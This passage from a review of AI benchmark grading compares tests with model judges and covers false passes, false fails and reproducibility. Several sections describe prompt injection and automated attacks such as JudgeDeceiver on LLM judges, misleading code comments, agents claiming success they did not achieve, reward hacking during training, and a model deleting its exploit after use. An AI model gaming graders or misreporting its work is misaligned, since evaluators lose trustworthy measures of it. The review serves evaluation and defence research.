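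Marking several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. On the coding records, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested did worse when it marked four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. Gerek's team had their judge mark about ten criteria at once, though in a much shorter text.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that marking a whole rubric at once did not clearly reduce accuracy on chemistry answers and health conversations. Three judges got between 70% and 80% of individual criteria right, and marking the whole rubric changed their accuracy by at most about two points. The length of the material may explain why the two studies differ. *RubricEval* (2026) has another 3,486 cases for testing judges on single criteria, but they come from instruction-following tasks rather than code.

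A simple calculation shows how errors of this size affect a rubric score. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. If a patch truly satisfies a share *t* of the rubric's weight, its average score will be:

0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t

A perfect patch would average 0.9, and one that deserved 0.7 would average 0.66, so the gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.24. If the errors were also independent, a perfect patch would have about a 35% chance of getting full marks on a ten-item rubric. In practice, errors can occur together. In django-10914, a patch lost four criteria because of one misread line.

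## How model judges can be manipulated

A judge that only reads a patch never loads a planted `conftest.py` file, but the agent can still choose words that make bad work look good.

| | Tests run the submission | A judge reads the submission |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Code in a process | Words in a prompt |
| What an attack changes | The report of what happened | The judge's interpretation of the work |
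| How reliably it works | Usually every time on the same harness | It varies with the judge, the task and the wording |
| How far it can reach | Sometimes every score in the benchmark | Usually one verdict |

Code can also remove its own traces. Wang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model deleted its exploit after running it. Text can influence a judge only if it is in the judge's input, so an auditor who keeps that input can find the text later. The difference is smaller if the judge can run commands, because misleading text might also get it to run something harmful.

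### Instructions addressed to the judge

A judge usually receives the evaluator's instructions and the submission in the same prompt. If the submission contains an instruction to the judge, the judge may follow it as if the evaluator had written it. This is called *prompt injection*. In a coding task, the instruction could be in a comment, stored text or the program's printed output.

WebArena is vulnerable to this attack. Two of its answer checks insert the agent's final answer directly into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends. Wang and colleagues nevertheless rated injection flaws among the less severe in their audit. That rating is weak evidence that judges are safe, because they listed a model judge in the evaluation method of only one of the ten benchmarks, WebArena. Their WebArena exploit also replaced the judge's replies with its own, so it didn't test whether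 an injection would work on a real judge.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack from the time of GPT-4. The judge had to choose the best of several answers, and the attacker controlled one answer without seeing the others. The attacker used an automated search to find wording that would make the judge prefer that answer over made-up alternatives. On four open models, the attack succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time on average, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten injection. Wording tuned on Llama-3-8B also succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4, so the attacker didn't need access to the target judge.

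Those judges are old, and an agent in the middle of a coding task is unlikely to run such a search. There is less research on judges of code. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) introduced what it calls the first benchmark for attacks on AI graders of student programs. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on overt attacks like injection and neglected subtler edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged but lead the judge to accept flawed code.

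### Comments, names and other surface cues

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested edits of this subtler kind. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong program per problem. They removed all comments, then applied one type of edit at a time without changing what the program did. The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted the Python programs.

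| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment says the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment suggests an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment suggests a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describe the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| An extra function that nothing uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |

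A comment claiming that the code was correct made GPT-4o accept more programs, both right and wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter without the comment but was affected more by it. The comment raised the share of wrong Python programs it accepted from 19.3% to 34.7%.

Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect, and they lowered the submission's marks. No attacker would want that, but an honest agent could lose marks the same way by leaving an outdated comment in its patch.

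Deleting comments before judging would remove four of the six changes but not the random variable names, which made all three large commercial judges more likely to accept wrong Python programs. Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict didn't eliminate the biases either.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may do better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) still found that judges gave too much credit for tidy names, clear structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a person gave 2.

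### Failures described as successes

Some judges also read the agent's account of its work, which gives the agent another way to mislead them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this using 800 records of agents working on websites. The researchers rewrote the agent's stated reasoning but left its actions and the screenshots unchanged, so any change in the verdict had to come from the rewritten reasoning.

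In one task, the agent had to book a hot-spring stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected the mistake. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, the same judge passed the run.

Invented progress of this kind raised the rate of false passes by 20 to 30 percentage points for the judges GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more confident style without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Some judges were less affected, and the largest increase reported for o4-mini was 7.5 points.

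Agents make such claims even when no one has rewritten their words. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. Five judges, each tried with several prompts, had to tell these runs from real successes. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

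Advani also reports a best judge AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, but that figure is much less informative. It measures how well the judge separates failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure. A perfect judge would mark both kinds as failures, and so would score no better than chance.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, a method intended to make a judge less likely to accept such claims. It starts by testing a general rubric on runs whose true outcomes are known. A model then uses the judge's mistakes to rewrite the rubric. The finished rubric directs the judge to evidence such as error messages and confirmed orders.

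On 52 failed customer-service runs, the judge passed nine with the general rubric and six with the rewritten one. In one of the three failures caught only with the rewritten rubric, the booking system had reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. False passes fell by a third, although the paper describes the reduction as roughly half, and a difference of three cases could easily be chance (p = 0.248). With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful runs. On a shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

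Quinn and colleagues used one small model as both agent and judge, and none of the three studies involved grading code. A judge that receives only a patch doesn't see the agent's closing message, but it does see the patch's comments, which can contain the same claims.

### Work that fits the rubric but not the task

An agent can also satisfy every criterion in a rubric without doing what the user wanted. The judge may then apply the rubric correctly and still give a false pass, because the fault is in the criteria.

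*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by models reward unsupported answers. Each task asks for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. One model writes a rubric from the question and documents. An attacking model then reads the rubric and writes an answer to get a high score. A judge marks this answer alongside a prepared honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a separate verifier finds that it breaks the task's rules on honesty.

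One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents contained no trials of prevention. A rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full marks on that point for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant the drug had no chance of working. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

| Rubrics | Share exploited |
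|---|---|
| Written by 11 models, 150 tasks | 8% (Claude Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Written by the same models, 45 hard tasks | 36% (Claude Opus 5) to 98% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Written to follow each task's honesty rules, same 45 tasks | 0% |

The first row is the better estimate, since the researchers chose the 45 hard tasks because earlier rubrics had failed on them. The 0% result shows that better criteria can withstand this attacker, though whoever wrote them had to know what an honest answer looked like. When the researchers added a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, Opus 5's rate on the hard tasks fell only from 36% to 22%, and that drop could be due to chance.

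These tasks involve reading evidence rather than programming, but rubrics for code can have similar gaps. For example, a function that returns wrong results would still meet a criterion that requires it to return a result for every input.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before anyone uses the rubric. Their system, RubricArmor, has one model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric to catch it, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. This can repeat for up to seven rounds. In a simple example, a rubric about the capital of France accepted an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia, so the revised rubric also checked the city's location.

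The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor ranked the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the next best method. On the two test sets about code, it led the best alternative by only 0.7 and 1.2 points. This test measures how well a rubric ranks ordinary answers, not how well it resists an attacker. Training provides some further evidence, as models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

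### Training against a judge

A judge is much more likely to be exploited when its scores serve as rewards in training, because the model being trained can find a weakness by trial and error without understanding it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this process in models trained on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In the main medical run, both scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

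A stronger judge can be wrong too, but if the two judges differed only by a constant amount of strictness, their scores would rise and fall together. To reduce the problem, *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no criterion is a permanent target. This improved the stronger judge's late scores by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the largest science run, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

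Using a stronger judge during training also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Even with a stronger judge, answers became more complete but less accurate and less relevant, because the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included.

Some weaknesses are harder for a model to discover than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to show when training begins to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, reports that models exploited six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. It also describes a case where the trained model's answers fooled the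 stronger judge meant to expose the problem.

These experiments don't show how often an agent will fool a judge in a benchmark. A model in training gets constant feedback, but an agent in a benchmark normally gets one verdict per task and learns nothing from it. The results matter for benchmarks mainly because an agent may have learned before the evaluation what earns high scores from similar judges. The Qwen team's web-page model, for example, learned to write longer code because its judges gave longer code higher scores, and it could do the same in any benchmark whose judge scores long code higher.

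### Defences

Wang and colleagues recommend clearly marking everything the agent wrote, so that the judge can tell it from the evaluator's instructions. Their checklist also includes removing or neutralising text that looks like an instruction, requiring the judge to answer in a fixed format, and checking its scores against simple rules where possible. They didn't measure how much each step helps. Markers also don't stop false claims from misleading the judge. For example, a comment saying that the code works is not an instruction, and it can mislead the judge even when it is clearly marked as the agent's.

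Withholding the agent's commentary removes those claims, but it can also make genuine successes harder to recognise. In *Gaming the Judge*, judges recognised fewer of them without the agent's reasoning, with a drop of about 13 points for o4-mini. Some judges probably needed the reasoning to make sense of the actions. Advani tried removing the closing message, and then everything the agent had written, but no judge rose above the 0.65 limit. Withholding commentary may do less harm when judging patches, since a reviewer can often follow a code change without the author's explanation.

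A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning is easier to add. It cut the increase in GPT-4o's false passes from 27 points to 18, and o4-mini's from 7.5 to 3. But stronger warnings also made judges reject more successful runs, which suggests the judges became stricter without getting better at distinguishing real from invented progress.

Hiding the criteria should make a rubric harder to game, because the attacker in *ImpossibleRubrics* could read what would earn marks. The study didn't test an attacker without the rubric, so it doesn't show how much secrecy would help. Rubric Dropout is only loosely comparable, since the model eventually receives rewards based on all the criteria. Hiding a rubric also doesn't fix the problem of requirements its author forgot to include.

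Another option is to use judges from several developers. Qin and colleagues gave the same 45 attacks to three verifiers and changed nothing else.

| Verifier | Rubrics counted as exploited | Honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33%) | 0 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (67%) | 0 of 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (76%) | 3 of 45 |

The other two verifiers flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged, and many more. An evaluator who relied on Opus 5 alone would have reported less than half the rate that GPT-5.6 Sol gave. Qin and colleagues don't say which verifier was most accurate, and all three used the same written rules, so a mistake in those rules could affect all three. Voting also fails if the judges share a bias. The comment claiming correctness made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all more lenient. Repeated votes from one model help a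 little. With 32 votes instead of four, the effect of a confident style on GPT-4o fell by about a third.

People can check the judge, but they can't read every submission in a large benchmark, so evaluators have to choose which ones people review. When people could review only a fixed number of runs, Advani's simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. However, the classifiers depend on the habits of the agents they were trained on, so they might miss false successes from an agent that writes differently.

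*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, suggests a method that doesn't require a trained classifier. The evaluator reformats the code or rewords the rubric without changing its meaning, then asks for the verdict again. If the verdict changes, the case needs stronger evidence, which for a patch could be a programmer's review or a test run in an isolated grader.

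## False passes and false fails under each method

A grader gives a false pass when it accepts work that doesn't do the task, and a false fail when it rejects work that does. Every practical method produces some of both, so a benchmark score depends on the grader's mistakes as well as the model's ability.

### How the errors change a score

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *s* the share of correct work that the grader passes, and *f* the share of incorrect work that it passes. A perfect grader would have *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. For any other grader:

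observed pass rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Here p·s is the correct work that passes, and (1 − p)·f is the false passes.

In an invented example with two models, one is honest and solves 45% of the tasks. The tests pass 95% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work, so its score is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.455. This is close to the true rate only because the errors nearly cancel out. The tests wrongly reject 2.25% of all its submissions and wrongly pass 2.75%.

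The other model solves only 40% of the tasks, but it exploits the harness to forge a pass in 20% of the cases where the tests would have rejected its incorrect work. This raises *f* to 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.24 and the model's score to 0.524, which is higher than the stronger model's score.

Suppose a model judge reads the submissions instead. It passes 85% of correct work and 15% of incorrect work, so both its error rates are three times those of the tests on honest work. But forged test results don't affect it, and it ranks the two models correctly.

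| Grader | Correct work passed | Incorrect work passed (honest / cheating model) | Honest model's score | Cheating model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 100% | 0% / 0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Tests | 95% | 5% / 24% | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| Judge | 85% | 15% / 15% | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Both, with independent errors | 80.75% | 0.75% / 3.6% | 36.8% | 34.5% |

When *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (s − f), so the judge shrinks the true gap of 5 points to 3.5. Chance alone could easily hide a gap that small on a benchmark of 500 tasks. With enough tasks, a grader that makes many errors will still rank models correctly if it treats them all alike, while an accurate grader may rank them wrongly if its few errors favour one model.

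A little cheating can change the order. In this example, the cheating model would tie with the honest one if it forged a pass in about 8% of the cases that the tests would have rejected. The judge's ranking is also fragile, since the weaker model would catch up if misleading comments raised its *f* from 15% to about 21%. Moon and colleagues found that a single comment raised GPT-4o's false passes by more than that.

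The share of passes that are false depends on how good the model is as well as on *f*. With the same tests, about 6% of the honest model's passes are false, but half would be false for a model that solves only 5% of the tasks. The share of passes that TestJack refuted is therefore not an estimate of *f*.

The formula also does not account for the task's design. If a task asks only for a number, *p* measures how often the agent finds that number, however accurate the grader is.

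### Requiring two passes

An evaluator could require every submission to pass both the tests and the judge. If their errors are independent, their pass rates multiply for both correct and incorrect work, as in the last row of the table. Most false passes disappear, and the honest model ranks first again. But nearly a fifth of correct work fails, and both models score well below their true success rates.

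The errors may not be independent. If the task description leaves out a requirement, the person who wrote the tests and the judge may both overlook it. A patch that handles the common case but not an unusual one can pass a weak test and also look right to a reader. In the worst case, the false passes from the tests and the judge overlap as much as possible. With *s* unchanged, the honest model would then score 39.1% and the cheating model 41.3%, so the cheating model would again wrongly rank higher.

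One method can also catch an error that the other misses. A planted `conftest.py` can make a broken fix pass the tests, but it has no obvious place in a fix for a plotting function, so a judge might notice it more easily than an ordinary bug. Gerek and colleagues found that their rubric scores mostly agreed with test results, with disagreements in both directions.

To find out how two graders' errors overlap, an evaluator has to run both on the same submissions and have people establish which submissions are correct, because the graders' separate error rates don't show which errors they share.

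### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified was meant to have few false fails. To create it, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. Progress on the benchmark later slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

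The company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | The tests demand a particular implementation and reject others that work |
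| Wide tests | 18.8% | The tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Various |

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. A user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to show the types programmers declared for their variables. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name. The name isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test can run.

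The tests for sympy-18199 came from a change that fixed three reported problems with one function in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. o3 had consistently passed the other 362, so their tests can be passed, but the audit didn't check them for subtler faults. Even if all 362 were sound, 16.4% would be higher than the 5–10% estimated by the research organisation Epoch AI.

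This audit also provides little evidence about false passes, because its tasks were chosen from those a model repeatedly failed. Tests so weak that almost any patch passes would rarely produce such failures.

Faulty tests can also affect models unequally. In django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled while working that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1. It also solved 31 tasks OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the published fix can pass a narrow test that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail, so *s* is higher for the first model. Every model OpenAI questioned could reproduce the fix or details of the description word for word on at least some tasks.

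### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter analyzed the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

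The 445 unflagged tasks are counted as sound in these percentages, although neither review examined them, so the true share of flawed tasks could be higher. The result still covers the benchmark much better than the earlier audit did, because the filter was applied to every task.

OpenAI's four categories of broken tasks are overly strict tests, descriptions that omit a requirement, misleading descriptions, and tests that cover too little of the requested feature. Tests in the last category cause false passes. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. The 30% estimate includes these tasks, so it isn't the share of correct work that the tests reject.

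The top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because solving only the sound tasks would give a score of at most 70%. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the unstated requirements, remembered the fix or found it online. Cursor's experiments suggest that retrieving the fix was common, at least for some models.

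An audit's method can influence which kind of error it finds. OpenAI's filter examined records of failed attempts, which make overly strict tests easier to notice. TestJack started from patches that had passed and found many false passes on SWE-bench Pro. The two results are compatible, since the same benchmark can reject good work on some tasks and accept bad work on others.

OpenAI attributes much of the problem to where the tests come from. Maintainers write them to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with the contributor. They have no reason to make the tests accept every other solution to the issue.

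### What maintainers would accept

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most software projects apply. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told who or what had written them, and either accepted each one or requested changes.

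Maintainers can disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

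In terms of the formula, METR treated the maintainers as graders with *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0, then solved for *p*. This assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Some maintainers might also have recognised the human patches, since these were already part of the projects.

The maintainers rejected patches for not fixing the issue, breaking other code, or having poor code quality. Only the first two are clearly false passes for a benchmark that claims to measure whether a model can resolve an issue. Poor quality also counts as a false pass if someone uses the score to predict how many patches a project would accept. A model can get better at resolving issues without producing many more patches that maintainers would accept. Accepted patches were hardly more common for Claude 4 Opus than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's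 patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality.

The result held under a looser standard of acceptance. When METR also counted patches that the reviewer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were again about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches met this standard.

The grading method can make a large difference when evaluators turn scores into forecasts. METR used the same SWE-bench tasks to estimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks, so both estimates are rough, and METR considers only the large difference between them reliable.

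METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems.

The study also offers a little evidence on false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, across 27 issues, and found a valid patch among them for one issue. METR didn't select these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 19%. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, which comes from tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed.

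### What a grader misses without execution

A judge that only reads code avoids faulty tests, but it has to predict what the code will do. Two versions of the *PaperBench* benchmark (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) show how much this can matter. Agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code, and each submission must include a script that runs the experiments.

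In the full version, the evaluators copy the submission to a fresh machine with a GPU and run the script. A model judge then marks the submission against a rubric written with one of the paper's authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria of three types.

| Type of criterion | Simplified example | Main evidence for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The submission contains code to test a forecasting method | Source code |
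| Execution | That code ran on every listed model and dataset, and recorded the scores | Source code and the log of the run |
| Result match | The scores show that removing one part of the method makes it less accurate | The log and the files that the run produced |

PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version, grades submissions on only the code-development criteria, without running the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same agent software. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was 0.48, which Starace and colleagues call weak. They recommend Code-Dev only as a rough early indication of how an agent would do on the full benchmark.

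The 19-point difference shows that a score for written code can greatly overstate how much of a paper an agent has replicated. It does not measure false passes, because the full benchmark has more requirements and an agent can write correct code without ever running the experiments. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, which suggests that many attempted little of the work in the papers.

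Starace and colleagues reject grading on code-development criteria alone because a reader can't fully determine whether code is correct without running it. If a reader could, those criteria would be enough in principle, since fully correct code would produce the right results when run. Their judge was also imperfect at reading, with an F1 score of 0.83 on submissions that people had marked by hand, where random marking would get 0.49.

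Grading one submission cost about $66 in the full version of PaperBench and $10 in Code-Dev, which also needs no GPU. *DeepCode* (2025) and *ReproAgent* (2026), which both present agents that turn papers into code, report Code-Dev scores. A higher Code-Dev score means that a judge found more of the required code, but it doesn't show whether that code reproduces the results.

Running the submission doesn't prevent false passes either if the judge relies on the submission's output. The agent has the paper, so it knows which results to report. A fresh run exposes numbers that the agent saved in advance, but a program could write the paper's numbers to a file during the run. When grading result-match criteria, the judge sees the main script and the output but not the rest of the source code, so it could miss this. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes, and suggest testing judges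 with deliberately deceptive submissions.

### Combining tests with a judge

Some developers now run the tests first and send only the passing submissions to a judge. GSO, a benchmark in which agents make real software faster, works this way. A patch has to pass the correctness tests and achieve at least 95% of the speed-up from an expert's patch. GSO's developers then use a system they call HackDetector, in which GPT-5 compares the two patches, given the tests and a short rubric for telling real improvements from reward hacking. GPT-5 judges the patch several times, and the majority verdict decides.

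One task was to speed up row selection in a data library. The library can fetch consecutive rows much faster than scattered ones, so the code has to check whether the requested rows are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked only the first, middle and last row numbers. If a user asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, the patch would treat them as consecutive and return row 3 instead of row 7. The tests included no list like this, but a reader can see the problem in the code.

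HackDetector flagged 18% of all attempts as hacks that had passed the correctness tests. The speed requirement eliminated most of these, leaving 1–5% of attempts. Removing the flagged patches still moved o3 from second to sixth place in the ranking. GSO's developers checked hundreds of flagged patches by hand while tuning the system. That helps limit false alarms but wouldn't reveal hacks that the system missed.

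The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, which the AI company Reflection used to train its Beam model. For software tasks, the harness applied the model's patch in a separate environment and ran the tests there. A judge then examined the patches that passed. If it found reward hacking, the attempt received no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's rubric during training as the model discovered new hacks.

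A judge that reviews only passing submissions can reduce false passes but cannot correct false fails, and it may add false fails by rejecting honest work. Reflection therefore also used judges to check the tests before training began, with a separate judge for each kind of error.

One judge looked for ambiguity, where the tests would reject a reasonable solution. It checked whether the task description and repository justified everything the tests required. Where practical, it also wrote an alternative solution and ran the tests on it. A judge like this might have caught the unstated function name that the tests required in pylint-4551.

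**Verifier strength.** Another judge looked for tests that would accept an incorrect solution. It listed the task's requirements before seeing the hidden tests, so the tests couldn't influence the list. It then checked whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tried to write incomplete solutions that passed.

Reflection discarded any task that failed these checks. It could do this because it had collected several million candidate tasks across all subjects, of which it kept nearly one million. A benchmark with 500 tasks can discard far fewer before it becomes too small. Discarding tasks could also change what the benchmark measures, because the remaining tasks may be mainly those that are easy to describe and test.

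## Whether a score can be reproduced

A grader may give the same verdict every time on its owner's machine but a different one on someone else's. Reproducibility therefore involves four separate questions.

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Does the same grader give the same verdict twice? | Flaky tests, or random variation in a model judge |
| Do other people get the same verdict? | Different machines, settings or benchmark versions |
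| Can anyone get it a year later? | Packages and judge models that have changed or disappeared |
| Can an outsider check how the grader reached it? | Missing logs, or answers that the evaluator keeps secret |

All four questions concern grading the same submission again. Running the agent again produces a new submission, which adds more variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used.

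Stable scores don't prove that the agent is stable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes repeat scores that barely varied because the scorer gave the same score to quite different runs.

### Flaky tests

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. It might depend on random numbers or require a program to respond within a second. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites earlier research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky.

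SWE-bench requires every listed test to pass, so the chance that a correct patch fails at random grows with the number of tests. The median task has 52 tests. If each failed at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch would fail about 5% of the time.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, checked how well old verdicts can be reproduced. They took the patches from 1,929 evaluations in the published archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and uses SWE-bench Verified results to choose between versions. They reran the tests on these patches three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

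In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new verdicts contradicted the archived one. Seven of these disagreements disappeared on a second machine, even though the first machine had returned the same verdict every time. Rebuilding the container images also changed the majority verdict of three runs in 16 cases (0.83%).

The best version of the agent stayed in first place throughout. It had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so a few changed verdicts could not reverse their order, though they could easily reverse a lead of one or two tasks. The study also kept the agent's history fixed, but different verdicts during the original run might have led the agent to develop different versions.

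### Packages that the tests download

Some tests download packages while they run, and a package may have changed or disappeared by the next run. The site that supplies it may also limit requests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which evaluates two coding models, describes repairing some benchmark graders for this reason.

An evaluator can avoid these problems by storing the packages in advance and cutting off the network, but the grader may then reject correct work. Ding and colleagues tested the offline option in SWE-bench Pro, where some tasks use Go and download packages during testing. All 59 previously accepted Go patches that they could compare still passed, but with a sample this small, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 5%. On another Go task, even the reference solution failed every offline run because it could not download its packages.

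The researchers also chose 11 tasks where the reference solution changes a package version, and stored the packages that each reference solution needed. All 11 reference solutions then passed offline. They also tested 15 correct-looking patches from models, all of which the official grader had accepted. Six failed every time because they needed packages that had not been stored, and all six passed once the researchers added them.

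The researchers picked these tasks because they expected problems, so six in 15 is not a typical rate. But the result shows that an evaluator who tests an offline grader only on the reference solution can miss false fails, and that those fails can recur on every run.

### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much a score depends on the machine by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and agent software under six resource settings.

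| Resource limit | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly the recommended amount | 5.8% | — |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

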